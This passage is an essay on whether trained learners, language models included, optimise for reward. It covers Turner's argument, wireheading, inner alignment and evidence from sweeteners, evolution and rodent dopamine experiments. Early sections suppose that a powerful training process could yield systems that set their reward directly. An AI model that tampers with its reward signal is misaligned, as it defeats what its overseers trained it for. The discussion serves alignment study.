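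In his 2025 post, Turner withdrew an earlier argument that a learner forms its main values before it has any idea of reward. He had overlooked that language models read about reward before anyone trains them with it. The argument still seems sound for people, who value friends and interests long before they hear of a reward system. Most drinkers probably liked sweet things years before they heard of dopamine, which is some evidence against the idea that they like sweetness as a means to dopamine.

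### Objections to Turner's account

Since 2023 a note has limited the essay's scope to methods in which a learner adjusts its behaviour after reward without planning ahead. People do plan, at least for important decisions, so some critics think that a capable planner, choosing by expected future reward, will optimize for reward after all. They say that people also optimize for reward, but badly, because they picture a few vivid outcomes instead of adding up all the expected reward. For instance, someone might refuse a machine that offers perfect experiences because she pictures her family's grief more vividly than the pleasures. That could be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. If choosing reward shows that people optimize for it, and refusing reward shows that they do it badly, no choice would count against the claim.

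Another reply is that the goal of maximising reward, which training does not give a learner by default, may not even be well defined. Because a learning program runs on a physical computer, one trained system's goal might be for the reward function's code to return a high number, another's for a certain memory cell to hold one, and a third's for a transistor to misfire. Each of these goals concerns a fact about the world, and all of them could produce equally high reward during training. For the cola drinker, the possible goals include the firing of certain neurons, the release of dopamine, and the changes in her brain that follow. Anyone who says the drinker seeks her reward signal should be able to say which of these she would accept in place of the others.

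According to the same reply, wireheading can happen anyway. A powerful enough training process would tend to find systems that set the reward directly, whatever goals those systems have. In the reply's analogy to people, the reward circuitry is the training process and the rest of the brain is the system it trains. You know that an electrode would produce enormous reward, but that information isn't in your reward circuitry. Once the electrode is in place, though, the circuitry reinforces whatever keeps it there, and soon you want to keep it. Addiction would work in much the same way when someone tries a drug without foreseeing how it will change what she wants.

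One commenter objected that training can only reinforce behaviour the learner tries, and doubted that any method could avoid this. That seems right, and it matters when stimulation is used to test motives. A person who already has an electrode and won't give it up may not have wanted one beforehand. Her choice shows what motivates her only if she makes it knowing what the electrode does but before she has felt its effect.

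### Whether refusing to wirehead is a failure

Most people would presumably decline the electrode, and alignment writers disagree about how to describe this. The forum answer *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind* treats it as fairly clear that human values are an inner alignment failure with respect to the brain's reward circuitry, because people do not wirehead.

*The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on AI that would learn as brains do, defines inner alignment in a way that would support this. Inner alignment holds when the appeal of an imagined plan accurately reflects the innate drives the plan would trigger. By this definition, a perfectly aligned person would find the electrode as attractive as the reward it would bring, and someone who knows what it would do and still recoils is misaligned.

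The participant who rejected this description in the forum exchange described earlier argued that establishing a failure takes two steps. One must first be able to say that, under some conditions of learning, the system ought to end up maximising a certain quantity, and then show that it learned something else. In his view, the first step is missing for human reward, because people do not sample possible lives widely enough for anyone to expect them to learn to maximise it. His opponent thought a reward circuit's objective was still clearly to maximise its own activity. The first participant replied that the circuit's objective was whatever behaviour it tends to produce.

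They disagree about whether a signal that strengthens behaviour thereby sets a goal, but apparently not about what people do, so observing cola drinkers is unlikely to settle the question. However, calling people misaligned with their reward circuitry is hard to reconcile with the reward-seeking reading. If people are misaligned because they decline to maximise their reward signal, they are poor examples of agents that pursue it.

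### A toy example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows which choices could distinguish the accounts. Suppose a sweet taste brings 5 units of reward, calories add 3, and direct stimulation of the reward circuitry brings 10. Ordinary cola then yields 8 units, diet cola 5, and water none.

| | Stimulation | Ordinary cola | Diet cola | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to someone who wants immediate reward | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
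| Worth to someone who wants only sweet taste | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Worth to someone who wants taste and counts calories as a cost of 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Worth to someone who wants total reward and expects sugar to cost 4 units later | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

A drinker who maximises immediate reward ranks stimulation first, then ordinary cola, diet cola and water, so she never chooses diet cola when ordinary cola is available at the same price. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event only if it can do so and the event raises its reward. She therefore has no instrumental goal to replace sugar with sweetener, which lowers her reward from 8 to 5, but she has a reason to replace water with diet cola, which raises it from 0 to 5.

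The drinker who cares only about taste values the two colas equally and might buy either. The drinker who also counts calories against a drink values diet cola at 5 and ordinary cola at only 1, because she subtracts a penalty of 4 for the calories. Any penalty above zero would make her prefer diet cola, but its size matters when diet cola is unavailable. With a penalty of 4 she would still choose ordinary cola over water, but with a penalty above 5 she would choose water.

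So far it looks as if a preference for diet cola rules out reward-seeking. It rules out only the short-sighted kind. Someone who wants as much reward as possible over her whole life may expect sugar to cost her some of it later, perhaps through poor health. If $L$ is the reward she expects to lose, ordinary cola is worth $8 - L$, and she prefers diet cola whenever

$$8 - L < 5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad L > 3.$$

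If she gives later reward only half the weight of present reward, the later loss has to exceed 6. In the table she expects a loss of 4 and gives it full weight. At half weight, she would rank the drinks in the same order as the drinker who likes the taste and worries about calories, with diet cola first, then ordinary cola, then water. Only the stimulation would then distinguish the two drinkers, because she ranks it above every drink and the other drinker has no use for it.

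Even then, the offer is a good test only if the stimulation is safe and leaves the rest of her life undisturbed, and she believes this. Few real drugs or electrodes come close to meeting these conditions. If she expects stimulation to reduce her later reward by more than 5 units, it is worth less to her than diet cola and she will refuse it, like everyone else. One commenter on Turner's 2025 post suspects that many people avoid drugs for this reason, since drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime, but thinks many would try reliable wireheading if they could.

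Another commenter describes the rise in obesity as a weaker human form of reward optimization, because modern food is much more rewarding than food used to be. By the numbers in the table, eating more of a tastier food is equally consistent with seeking reward and seeking taste, so it would be evidence of reward-seeking only if the same people also took reward without the food.

The other half of Turner's test, the task without the reward, can also separate the two drinkers. Suppose a drug blocked the reward from taste but left the taste unchanged. A reward-seeker would then get nothing from diet cola and only the 3 units that come from calories in ordinary cola. Someone who wanted sweetness for itself would still value both at 5. Only the first few choices would be informative, and only if the reward-seeker knew what the drug did. After that, learning would make the two harder to tell apart,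 because a taste that no longer brought reward might slowly lose its appeal for the other drinker too.

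## Evidence from evolution and health on sweetness as a proxy for fitness

The claim that sweetness is a proxy for fitness assumes that sweetness once correlated with something that raised fitness, and the evidence for that correlation comes mostly from comparing species. Writers who say that sweetener users defeat evolution's objective also make the stronger claim that these users have lower fitness as a result. Trials and cohort studies of sweeteners measure weight and disease, which are at best loosely connected to fitness.

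### Sweetness as a guide to energy

The anthropologist Stephen Wooding explains in Sapiens' *Is a “Sweet Tooth” Genetic?* that tasting sugar would have helped our ancestors judge a plant's calories from one bite, before they spent effort gathering and processing it.

Babies like sweetness before they could have learned to like it from sweet foods. Ayres, Agranonik and colleagues (2012), in *Intrauterine Growth Restriction and the Fetal Programming of the Hedonic Response*, filmed sixteen one-day-old preterm infants tasting sugar solution or water. Those who had grown better in the womb showed more pleasure at the sugar, though the sample was very small. *The sweet tooth of infancy* followed a larger group and found a mild preference for a sweet solution over water at 3, 6 and 12 months. The ratio comparing how much of each they drank averaged 0.56 to 0.58, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

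An inborn liking for sweetness fits the energy account, but it also fits others. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, researchers generally believe that the liking draws children to breast milk, which is sweet. Milk can't fully explain the liking, since kittens suckle well even though cats probably can't taste sugar.

*Why Do Sugars Taste Good?* (Ramirez, 1990) makes the best case against the energy account. Starch supplies as much energy per gram as sugar but is tasteless to people. Sugar also holds water, which dilutes the calories in sweet foods. Ramirez tabulated raw foods that people eat, and the averages fit poorly with the idea that sweetness measures energy.

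| Raw food | Energy (kcal per gram) | Sugar by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 0.51 | 7.6% |
| Vegetables | 0.29 | 2.6% |
| Nuts and seeds | 5.78 | 4.5% |

Nuts and seeds contain less sugar than fruit but about eleven times the energy. The energy a solution must contain before people recognise it as sweet also differs between sugars, at about 46 kcal per litre for glucose and 18 for fructose. Ramirez concludes that mammals came to like sugars because most plants contain them and they are easy to detect, rather than for any special nutritional merit.

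This weakens the proxy reading less than it seems to, because a proxy needs only to have improved the choices that ancestors actually faced. In the table, fruits are both sweeter and richer in energy than vegetables, so a forager choosing between fruit and leaves would have got more energy by picking the sweeter food, although the same rule would have led her to undervalue nuts. If Ramirez is right, sweetness was still a proxy for edible plant food. His figures do rule out the idea that sweetness tracked calories accurately before chemists made artificial sweeteners.

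### Animals that lost the taste

Cats are indifferent to sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to the gene for TAS1R2, one of the two proteins that form the sweet receptor. The cat's version is missing 247 DNA letters. This deletion shifts how the rest of the gene is read, and cells apparently never make the protein. Six unrelated domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion.

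Li and colleagues could not tell whether cats gave up plants before or after losing the ability to taste sweetness. Cats may have lost the sense because they no longer needed it, or an ancestor may have lost it by accident and then turned to meat because plants no longer appealed to it.

Repeated losses of the sweet receptor are stronger evidence than a loss in one family of animals. Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, compared diet with the state of the receptor across Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and seals. They predicted that species living on meat, fish or shellfish, or swallowing food whole, would lack the receptor and that the others would have it. They inferred its loss in 27 species, all of which they had expected to lack it, and traced these losses to 11 separate events. All 11 species they expected to have the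 receptor did. Five other species still had it despite a diet that should have made it useless. Wolsan and Sato suggest that the loss is not yet complete in these five, or that the receptor's proteins have other functions in the body.

That is 38 correct predictions out of 43, though related species are not independent tests. The pattern extends beyond Carnivora. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* describes a survey of 42 bat species in which the gene was intact in all but three, all of them vampire bats.

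The giant panda shows that such comparisons leave much open. It lives almost entirely on bamboo, which contains little sugar, so like a cat it has little use for a sweet tooth. Yet when Jiang, Josue-Almqvist and colleagues (2014), in *The Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth*, offered eight pandas a bowl of water and a bowl of sugar solution, the pandas strongly preferred most of the sugars and emptied the bowl in every session with fructose. Jiang and colleagues consider several explanations. Bamboo may contain an unknown compound that tastes sweet to pandas, or by chance no mutation that damages the sweet receptor has spread yet. They find it attractive to suppose that the receptor also does something useful in the gut or pancreas, in which case selection could preserve it even if pandas gained nothing from tasting sugar.

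When a lineage stops eating sugary food, selection no longer removes broken copies of the sweet taste gene, and the gene can be lost. This suggests that tasting sugar benefits the lineages that keep it. The losses do not show whether that benefit is energy or how the taste first arose. They are also evidence about detecting sweetness, whereas the diet cola example is about liking it. Ramirez separates the two and finds the ability to detect sugar easier to explain than why some animals will work for a taste alone.

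### Hummingbirds

Hummingbirds are more informative because their lineage gained the taste. Birds lack TAS1R2, probably because a dinosaur ancestor lost it, and chickens show no preference for sugar. Hummingbirds, however, live mainly on nectar. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) found that they detect sugar with a converted savoury receptor. In chickens and in swifts, the hummingbirds' closest relatives, this receptor responds to amino acids. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* (Cockburn, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed the ancestral receptors and dated the change to at least 22 million years ago, after the split from swifts.

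The conversion took many mutations in both of the receptor's proteins. Some were at sites with signs of positive selection, meaning that protein-changing mutations accumulated there faster than chance would explain. This is better evidence than a loss, because a gene can decay without selection but is unlikely to gain a complex new function without it. In other birds, though, sugar sensing does not match diet perfectly. Songbirds gained it separately, and *Early origin of sweet perception in the songbird radiation* (2021) traces it to a single early change and finds it in species with many different diets.

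Baldwin and colleagues also gave captive hummingbirds a choice between sucrose and the sweetener erythritol, which activates the birds' receptor but does not nourish them. The birds drank both equally. They abandoned plain water after three or four licks, about a quarter of a second, so they were judging by taste rather than by any effect of the sugar after swallowing. Only three or four birds took part in each test, but wild hummingbirds in California responded to erythritol in much the same way.

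So an animal whose sweet taste very probably evolved for finding nectar will drink something that tastes sweet but lacks the food value. This is a simple example of the proxy reading, without worries about weight to complicate it. However, the birds rejected sucralose, although it activates their receptor. They even refused sucrose with sucralose mixed in, shaking their heads and spitting as birds do at bitter plant compounds.

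### Brazzein and the gorilla

Plants made low-calorie sweeteners before chemists did. The fruit of *Pentadiplandra brazzeana*, an African plant, contains brazzein, a protein that *Sweet proteins* lists as 500 to 2,000 times as sweet as sucrose. Animals that eat the fruit spread the seeds. A plant that can attract them with a trace of protein saves the energy needed to fill its fruit with sugar.

In *Potential arms race in the coevolution of primates and angiosperms*, Guevara, Veilleux and colleagues (2016) compared the sweet receptors of 57 primates and other mammals to see which could taste brazzein. This ability depends on two positions in TAS1R3, one of the receptor's two proteins. Most African monkeys and apes have the version that tastes brazzein. Western gorillas have mutations at both positions, and although they eat a great deal of fruit, no one has seen them eat the fruit that contains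 brazzein. Guevara and colleagues propose that the mutations could be a counter-adaptation to a false signal.

Selection could close a loophole in this way, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a share $q$ of the sweet foods an animal meets are fakes, each of which costs it $c$ in fitness, while each real one is worth $b$. A mutation makes the animal ignore the fakes but also miss a fraction $m$ of the real ones. The mutation spreads if

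$$q\,c > (1-q)\,m\,b.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sweet food in twenty is a fake that wastes 1 unit and that each real one is worth 10. Over twenty foods, a mutant that skips the fake saves 1 unit but loses $190m$, where $m$ is the fraction of real foods it also skips. It comes out ahead only if it skips fewer than about one real food in 190. Selection can favor resistance to fakes when they are common and harmful and when some mutation blocks them without dulling the taste for sugar. Otherwise, animals do better by being fooled occasionally.

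The evidence that this happened in gorillas is weak. Guevara and colleagues looked for signs of positive selection on the gorilla's gene and found none. This doesn't refute their proposal, because a statistical test on a whole gene can easily miss two useful changes. But the proposal then rests only on a match between two mutations and a fruit that gorillas seem not to eat. Gorillas might have ignored the fruit for some other reason, and mutations at those positions would then have done no harm. The mutations might also have accompanied a weaker sense of sweetness in general. In *A comparison of taste thresholds for sweet and astringent-tasting compounds* (2003), gorillas responded to fructose only at concentrations of 70 to 80 millimolar, compared with 40 to 50 for chimpanzees and 10 to 20 for orangutans.

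*There is way too much serendipity* presents brazzein as a documented case of taste receptors mutating to shut out a low-calorie sweetener, but this is a plausible hypothesis that still needs testing. Researchers could check whether the gorilla receptor fails to respond to brazzein and still responds normally to sugar. If Guevara and colleagues are right about the other African primates, brazzein has always tasted sweet to them, and selection has not changed that.

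### Sweeteners and body weight

Whether diet drinks help people control their weight depends on what they replace. In one of the best-controlled comparisons with sugar, De Ruyter, Olthof and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children, mostly of normal weight, a daily 250 ml drink containing either sugar (104 kcal) or sweeteners. Neither the children nor the researchers knew which drink each child received. Over 18 months, the children on sugar gained 7.37 kg and those on sweeteners 6.35 kg. About a quarter of the children dropped out, but the difference of about a kilogram is substantial for one small drink a day.

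Trials comparing diet drinks with water disagree about which leads to more weight loss. Peters, Beck and colleagues (2016) put 303 adults on a year-long weight-loss programme, and those who drank diet drinks lost 6.2 kg while those who drank water lost 2.5 kg. The American Beverage Association funded the trial. Madjd, Taylor and colleagues (2015) found the reverse in dieting women over 24 weeks, with losses of 8.8 kg on water and 7.6 kg on diet drinks. Neither drink contains appreciable energy, so any difference must come from what else people ate.

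In 2023 the World Health Organization advised people not to use non-sugar sweeteners to control weight or reduce the risk of chronic disease. The advice does not cover people who already have diabetes. It rests on a review by Rios-Leyvraz and Montez (2022), which found opposite results in trials and cohort studies. In randomised trials, people assigned to more sweetener ended up about 0.7 kg lighter. In cohort studies, which follow people who choose their own diets, those who used more sweetener had a 76% higher risk of becoming obese, and heavy users of artificially sweetened drinks had a 23% higher risk of type 2 diabetes. The WHO gave little weight to the trials because most were short and it wanted evidence of lasting weight control. It made the recommendation conditional, its weaker grade, because differences between users and non-users might explain the cohort results.

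The SWEET trial, published in 2025, lasted longer than most sweetener trials. Its 341 overweight or obese adults spent two months on a low-energy diet and then ten months on a healthy diet with no limit on how much they ate. One group replaced sugary products with versions containing sweeteners, and the other avoided sweeteners. After a year the sweetener group had kept off 1.6 kg more, with no clear difference in markers of diabetes or heart disease. This weakens the WHO's objection that the benefit is only brief, although a year is still short and 1.6 kg is not much for someone with obesity.

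### Why trials and cohorts disagree

When cohort studies find that sweetener users are heavier and develop more diabetes, the most likely explanation is that weight gain leads people to switch to diet cola. Someone who is putting on weight, or whose doctor has warned her about diabetes, has a reason to switch, so a study would find this pattern even if the sweetener did nothing or helped a little. Researchers adjust for starting weight, but they rarely know how fast a person was already gaining weight or what her doctor had told her.

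Trials and cohort studies also make different comparisons. A trial specifies what the sweetener replaces, while a cohort study usually compares heavy users with light users, who could be drinking anything else instead. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2022) pooled cohort analyses that estimated the effect of replacing sugary drinks with artificially sweetened ones. The swap was associated with slightly lower weight, by about 0.12 kg a year. Cohort results are thus closer to trial results when the comparisons are more similar.

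Sweeteners could still cause long-term harm. Trials lasting about a year are too short to detect effects on heart disease or death, and a real effect could exist alongside the bias. For weight, though, the trials are the better evidence, and they show a small benefit when sweeteners replace sugar.

### From weight to fitness

This evidence does not measure fitness. A woman who weighs a kilogram less because she drinks diet cola does not necessarily have more or fewer children. Diabetes and heart disease mostly develop after people have had their children, so even a real increase in risk might have little effect on fitness, except by reducing the help that older people give their families.

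The few studies of reproduction concern pregnancy and conception. Halldorsson, Strøm and colleagues (2010) studied 59,334 pregnant Danish women and found that those who drank at least one artificially sweetened fizzy drink a day had 38% higher odds of giving birth early. Hatch, Wesselink and colleagues (2018) followed North American couples who were trying to conceive. Women who had at least one sugary drink a day were about 19% less likely to conceive in a given month than women who had none, while diet soda made little difference. People chose their own drinks in both studies, so the results have the same weakness as those of the cohort studies on weight. Taken at face value, the first result counts against sweeteners and the second against sugar. Neither study measured how many children people had over their lives, which would be much closer to fitness.

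The answer also depends on what the drinker would have had instead. The sugar in an ordinary cola supplies roughly 140 kcal. A forager short of food would have been worse off with a drink that tasted the same but supplied no energy, especially if she had worked to get it. Someone with plenty of food loses nothing by missing those calories, and if she would otherwise have drunk water, the main disadvantage of diet cola is its price.

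So the claim that users defeat evolution's objective confuses a lack of energy with a loss of fitness. Artificial sweeteners are designed not to deliver the energy that probably helped to make sweetness attractive, but this does not imply that users leave fewer descendants, and no good evidence suggests that they do. Contraception is a far better example of people satisfying an evolved desire at the expense of fitness, because it prevents births directly. In terms of the inequality above, $c$ is close to zero for most people who now drink diet cola, and it may be negative when the alternative is sugar. Selection would then not act against the taste for sweeteners, even over many generations.

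## Animal experiments that separate sweet taste, calories and dopamine

If a sweetener gives less reward than sugar, the difference should come from what sugar does after an animal swallows it. Experimenters can isolate this effect in mice and rats by breeding animals that cannot taste sweetness, putting sugar directly into the gut, silencing chosen nerve cells, or using light to activate the neurons that release dopamine, the brain chemical that people most often mean by "reward signal". Their results agree that a sweetener gives a mouse some, but not all, of the reward of sugar.

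### Sugar without the taste

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) tested whether sugar rewards an animal that cannot taste it. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, they used mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to pass on a sweet signal. The mice still learned to prefer sucrose. According to the review *Dietary sugars*, drinking it also released dopamine in their ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. Sucralose produced neither the preference nor the dopamine release.

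*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a similar test. Sweet-blind mice received sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Afterwards, two groups favoured the sucrose side, by 70% and 79%. A third group, which lacked a set of glucose-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus, split evenly between the sides.

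So sugar is rewarding to mice even when they can't taste it, but sucralose isn't. Taste also matters, since *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of dopamine and feeding, reports that normal animals prefer saccharin to water. Their preference for sucrose is stronger, even when the two are equally sweet, and they press levers more readily for it.

*Tasteless Food Reward*, a commentary on the 2008 experiment, said that the mice had developed their preference solely because of calories. The experiment does not quite establish this, because sucrose and sucralose differ in more than energy. *Dietary sugars* mentions later day-long tests in which mice of the same kind learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, although the two sugars supply about the same energy.

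### Taste and nutrition in separate circuits

In *Separate circuitries encode the hedonic and nutritional values of sugar* (2016), Tellez, Han and colleagues measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum while mice drank. They removed the pleasant taste by making the drink bitter, and removed the nutrition by replacing d-glucose, the ordinary form, with its mirror image l-glucose, which animals cannot use for energy. Spoiling the taste reduced dopamine release in the ventral (lower) striatum but not the dorsal (upper) striatum, while removing the nutrition reduced it in the dorsal striatum but not the ventral.

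Hungry mice drank much more of a bitter solution when drinking it delivered sugar to the gut than when it delivered sweetener. Destroying dopamine-responsive cells in the dorsal striatum weakened this effect of sugar, but destroying the corresponding cells in the ventral striatum did not.

One of the researchers, Ferreira, told Agency FAPESP that a sweet tooth may therefore reflect the brain's craving for calories more than an addiction to sweetness. That seems too strong, because although the experiment shows that hungry mice will put up with a bad taste to get sugar, mice also drink sweeteners that contain none. The two circuits may also overlap, since the sweet-blind mice in the 2008 study released dopamine in the ventral striatum without tasting sweetness. Still, research on fruit flies supports the idea of separate circuits. De Araujo (2016), in *Circuit Organization of Sugar Reinforcement*,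 describes a similar arrangement in the flies, with different dopamine neurons for the taste of sugar and its food value.

### How the gut distinguishes sugar from sweetener

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, let mice drink freely from a bottle of glucose and a bottle of the sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank about equally from both at first, shifted towards glucose within a day, and drank almost only glucose after two days. Mice without sweet receptors made the same shift. A test lasting a few minutes would have missed this shift, because the mice had to learn the difference from what happened after they drank.

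The team traced the signal from the gut along the vagus nerve, which links the internal organs to the brainstem, to a group of neurons there. When they cut the nerve, these neurons stopped responding to glucose. When they blocked the neurons' output in six mice, the mice never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener but still chose either one over water, so the attraction to sweetness persists without the gut signal.

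Tan and colleagues also supplied the signal artificially, by engineering the brainstem neurons so that a drug would activate them. They offered mice two flavoured drinks, and the less sweet one made up only 18% of what the mice drank. The researchers then added the drug to that drink, and after two days its share had risen to 61%. In mice without the engineered neurons, the share went from 19% to 21%.

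Mice also came to prefer MDG, a modified glucose that they cannot use for energy, over the sweetener. Fructose, which does supply energy, created no such preference, so the gut is not detecting calories. The difference seems to come from SGLT-1, a protein that carries glucose and MDG, but not fructose, into the cells of the gut wall. L-glucose probably does not engage this protein either, in which case the experiment by Tellez and colleagues cannot separate the effect of energy from the effect of glucose itself.

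So the gut also relies on a proxy. MDG activates the gut's sensor without nourishing the animal, much as sucralose activates the tongue's. The earlier toy example would be more accurate if it assigned units of reward to glucose instead of calories. Tan and colleagues suggest making sweeteners that activate both sensors, which would presumably be harder for a mouse, and perhaps a person, to tell from sugar.

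Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, looked for the cells in the gut wall that pass the signal to the nerve. They bred mice in which light would silence one type, neuropod cells, and threaded a flexible optical fibre into the gut. With the light on, eight of these mice chose sucrose over sucralose for 59% of their intake, compared with 91% for ordinary littermates under the same light. The preference returned once the light was off, which suggests that the mice had briefly lost the ability to tell the drinks apart, rather than their liking for sugar. Blocking the chemical messenger glutamate in the gut reduced the preference for sucrose in four mice from 82% to 44%.

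The two teams seem to disagree about whether sweeteners send a signal from the gut. Tan and colleagues found almost no response to acesulfame K, while Buchanan and colleagues recorded vagus nerve activity after acesulfame K, saccharin and sucralose. Tan's team examined neurons that responded to glucose, and Buchanan's found that sucralose excites a partly different set through a different chemical messenger, which may explain part of the conflict. On either account, any signal from a sweetener does not produce the preference that sugar does.

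Other details of the route are unsettled. Buchanan and colleagues found that blocking receptors for the gut hormone CCK left the preference for sucrose intact, whereas *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that the gut's sugar signal relies on CCK. The review *Learning of food preferences* lists several experiments in which rodents still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after branches of the vagus below the diaphragm were cut. Either another pathway can carry the signal or the surgery left some vagal fibres working.

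The Howard Hughes Medical Institute reports that Charles Zuker, who led Tan's team, believes people have essentially the same pathway. That is plausible, and tissue that Buchanan's team grew from one human donor's gut released glutamate in response to sucrose but not sucralose. But a 2026 review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, cautions that the animal findings do not establish what determines which foods children choose.

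### Adding dopamine to sucralose

These experiments show that sucralose lacks something that normally raises dopamine. In *Leptin regulates the reward value of nutrient*, Domingos, Vaynshteyn and colleagues (2011) tested this most directly by triggering dopamine release artificially. They made the dopamine neurons in the midbrains of mice sensitive to light and implanted an optical fibre above them. Every five licks at a particular spout set off a one-second laser pulse. When the spout held plain water, these mice licked it about 904 times in an hour, compared with about 225 times for control mice whose neurons did not respond to light.

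The researchers then gave mice ten-minute choices between two spouts.

- *Sucralose or water with the laser.* At a middling concentration of sucralose, control mice chose the sucralose 72% of the time, but the light-sensitive mice only 40%. At the highest concentration reported, the light-sensitive mice were close to indifferent.
- *Sucrose or water with the laser.* The light-sensitive mice preferred sucrose once it was concentrated enough, so stimulation without any taste or food was worth less to them than sugar.
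- *Sucrose or sucralose with the laser.* Control mice chose the stronger sucrose solution 90% of the time. The light-sensitive mice chose it 16% of the time.

Animals never preferred sucralose alone to sucrose, even when the sucralose was made sweeter by using a much higher concentration. They did prefer sucralose when it was paired with activation of their dopamine neurons.

The result shows that using a sweetener differs from stimulating reward circuitry directly. When the mice drank sucralose without the laser, their own circuitry determined the reward, which was lower than for sugar. The laser fired the dopamine neurons regardless of what the mice were drinking. If sucralose alone had given the full reward of sugar, the mice would have had no reason to prefer sucrose.

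After a day without food, the light-sensitive mice went back to sucrose, even though the sucralose still came with the laser. An injection of leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that reduces appetite, largely reversed the effect of fasting. The researchers also counted the dopamine neurons containing a protein that builds up in active cells.

| State of the mice | Active dopamine neurons after sucrose | Active dopamine neurons after sucralose with laser | Preference for sucrose over sucralose with laser |
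|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 14 | 34 | 16% |
| Fasted | 49 | 35 | 93% |
| Fasted, given leptin | 12 | 32 | 31% |

In each state the mice preferred the drink that activated more dopamine neurons, which looks like reward maximization. But in fed mice, sucralose without the laser activated about 15 neurons, as many as sucrose did, although mice prefer sucrose. The count may be too crude to detect a real difference, or dopamine activity may be only part of what makes sugar attractive.

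Even a perfect match would not show that the mice sought dopamine, because a pulse that strengthens whatever the mouse has just done will bring it back to the same spout anyway. Most comparisons also used only four to six mice, and the sucrose solutions were only about a third to a half as sugary as cola.

Related experiments support the main finding. *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food* gave mice the same choice and again found that fed mice preferred sucralose with the laser and that fasting shifted their preference towards sucrose. The review *Sugar addiction* describes a version that instead stimulated glucose-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus. This released dopamine in the striatum and made mice prefer sucralose to sucrose.

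Work by Salamone and colleagues seems to conflict with the laser experiments. *Putting desire on a budget* recounts that changing animals' dopamine function affected how hard they would work for a favourite food, but not which food they preferred when all of it was free. The results probably differ because the laser stimulation came with only one drink. A general rise in dopamine gives an animal no information about which drink to choose.

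### Saccharin or cocaine

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose either water sweetened with saccharin or an intravenous dose of cocaine, but not both. 94% of the rats preferred saccharin. Raising the dose of cocaine did not change this, and the rats also chose sucrose over cocaine. In a follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers required up to 16 times as many lever presses for saccharin as for cocaine to find the point at which rats valued them equally. They concluded that most rats value cocaine less than saccharin.

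The rats' choices and the amount of work required for each reward don't measure a signal in the brain, so they don't show that sweetness produces a bigger reward signal than cocaine or that the rats were seeking the bigger signal. If "more rewarding" just means "chosen more often", it can't explain why the rats chose saccharin.

If the signal is dopamine, the rats' preference for the sweetener over cocaine counts against the reward-seeking reading. Cocaine raises dopamine directly by blocking its removal, so a rat seeking the most dopamine would probably have chosen the drug. This does not refute the reading, because the drug takes effect more slowly than the taste, and animals tend to discount delayed rewards. The experiment does show that rats can value a sweet taste very highly when it brings no calories, as expected under the proxy reading.

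### Rats that stimulate their own brains

Animals have come closest to wireheading in experiments with electrodes. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds gave a rat brief shocks to the brain in an open field and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats press a lever to deliver the current. Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour, according to a textbook from Macmillan. The effect depended on the electrode's location. In one early set of 76 electrodes, 36 led rats to stimulate themselves repeatedly and 11 led them to avoid the current.

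NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that Olds and Milner inferred the current must have been rewarding or reinforcing in itself, because the rats got nothing else and pressed a lever for it about as often as rats do for natural rewards. "Rewarding" and "reinforcing" have different meanings, since an event can reinforce an animal's behaviour without being the animal's goal.

The rat in the open field did not know about the stimulation when it first wandered into the corner where the shocks were delivered. The shocks made it more likely to return, as food would have done, and stimulation from the lever likewise made rats more likely to press it. The experiment shows that direct stimulation can take over an animal's behaviour once the animal has access to it, but not that the rats wanted stimulation beforehand or that they eat sweet food as a substitute for it. The same limit applies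 to evidence from a person who already has an electrode.

An electrode is also imprecise, since it excites whatever cells and fibres lie near its tip. Domingos and colleagues used a laser, which was more selective, and found that activating dopamine neurons is enough to make a mouse lick for plain water, though at the strength they used, mice did not prefer this to sugar.

### Wanting and liking

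In the 1980s, most neuroscientists would have said that Olds's rats pressed the lever because it gave them pleasure. Roy Wise had proposed that dopamine signals become what we experience as "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". The psychologist Kent Berridge, who quotes Wise in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, also believed this until his own rat experiments changed his mind.

The experiments judged how much an animal liked a taste from its facial reactions. A rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, much as a human baby does. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews studies in which raising dopamine did not reliably increase rats' signs of liking sugar, and blocking it did not reliably reduce them, as it should have if dopamine produced pleasure. Raising dopamine did make rats run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for them, and lowering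 it reduced their effort.

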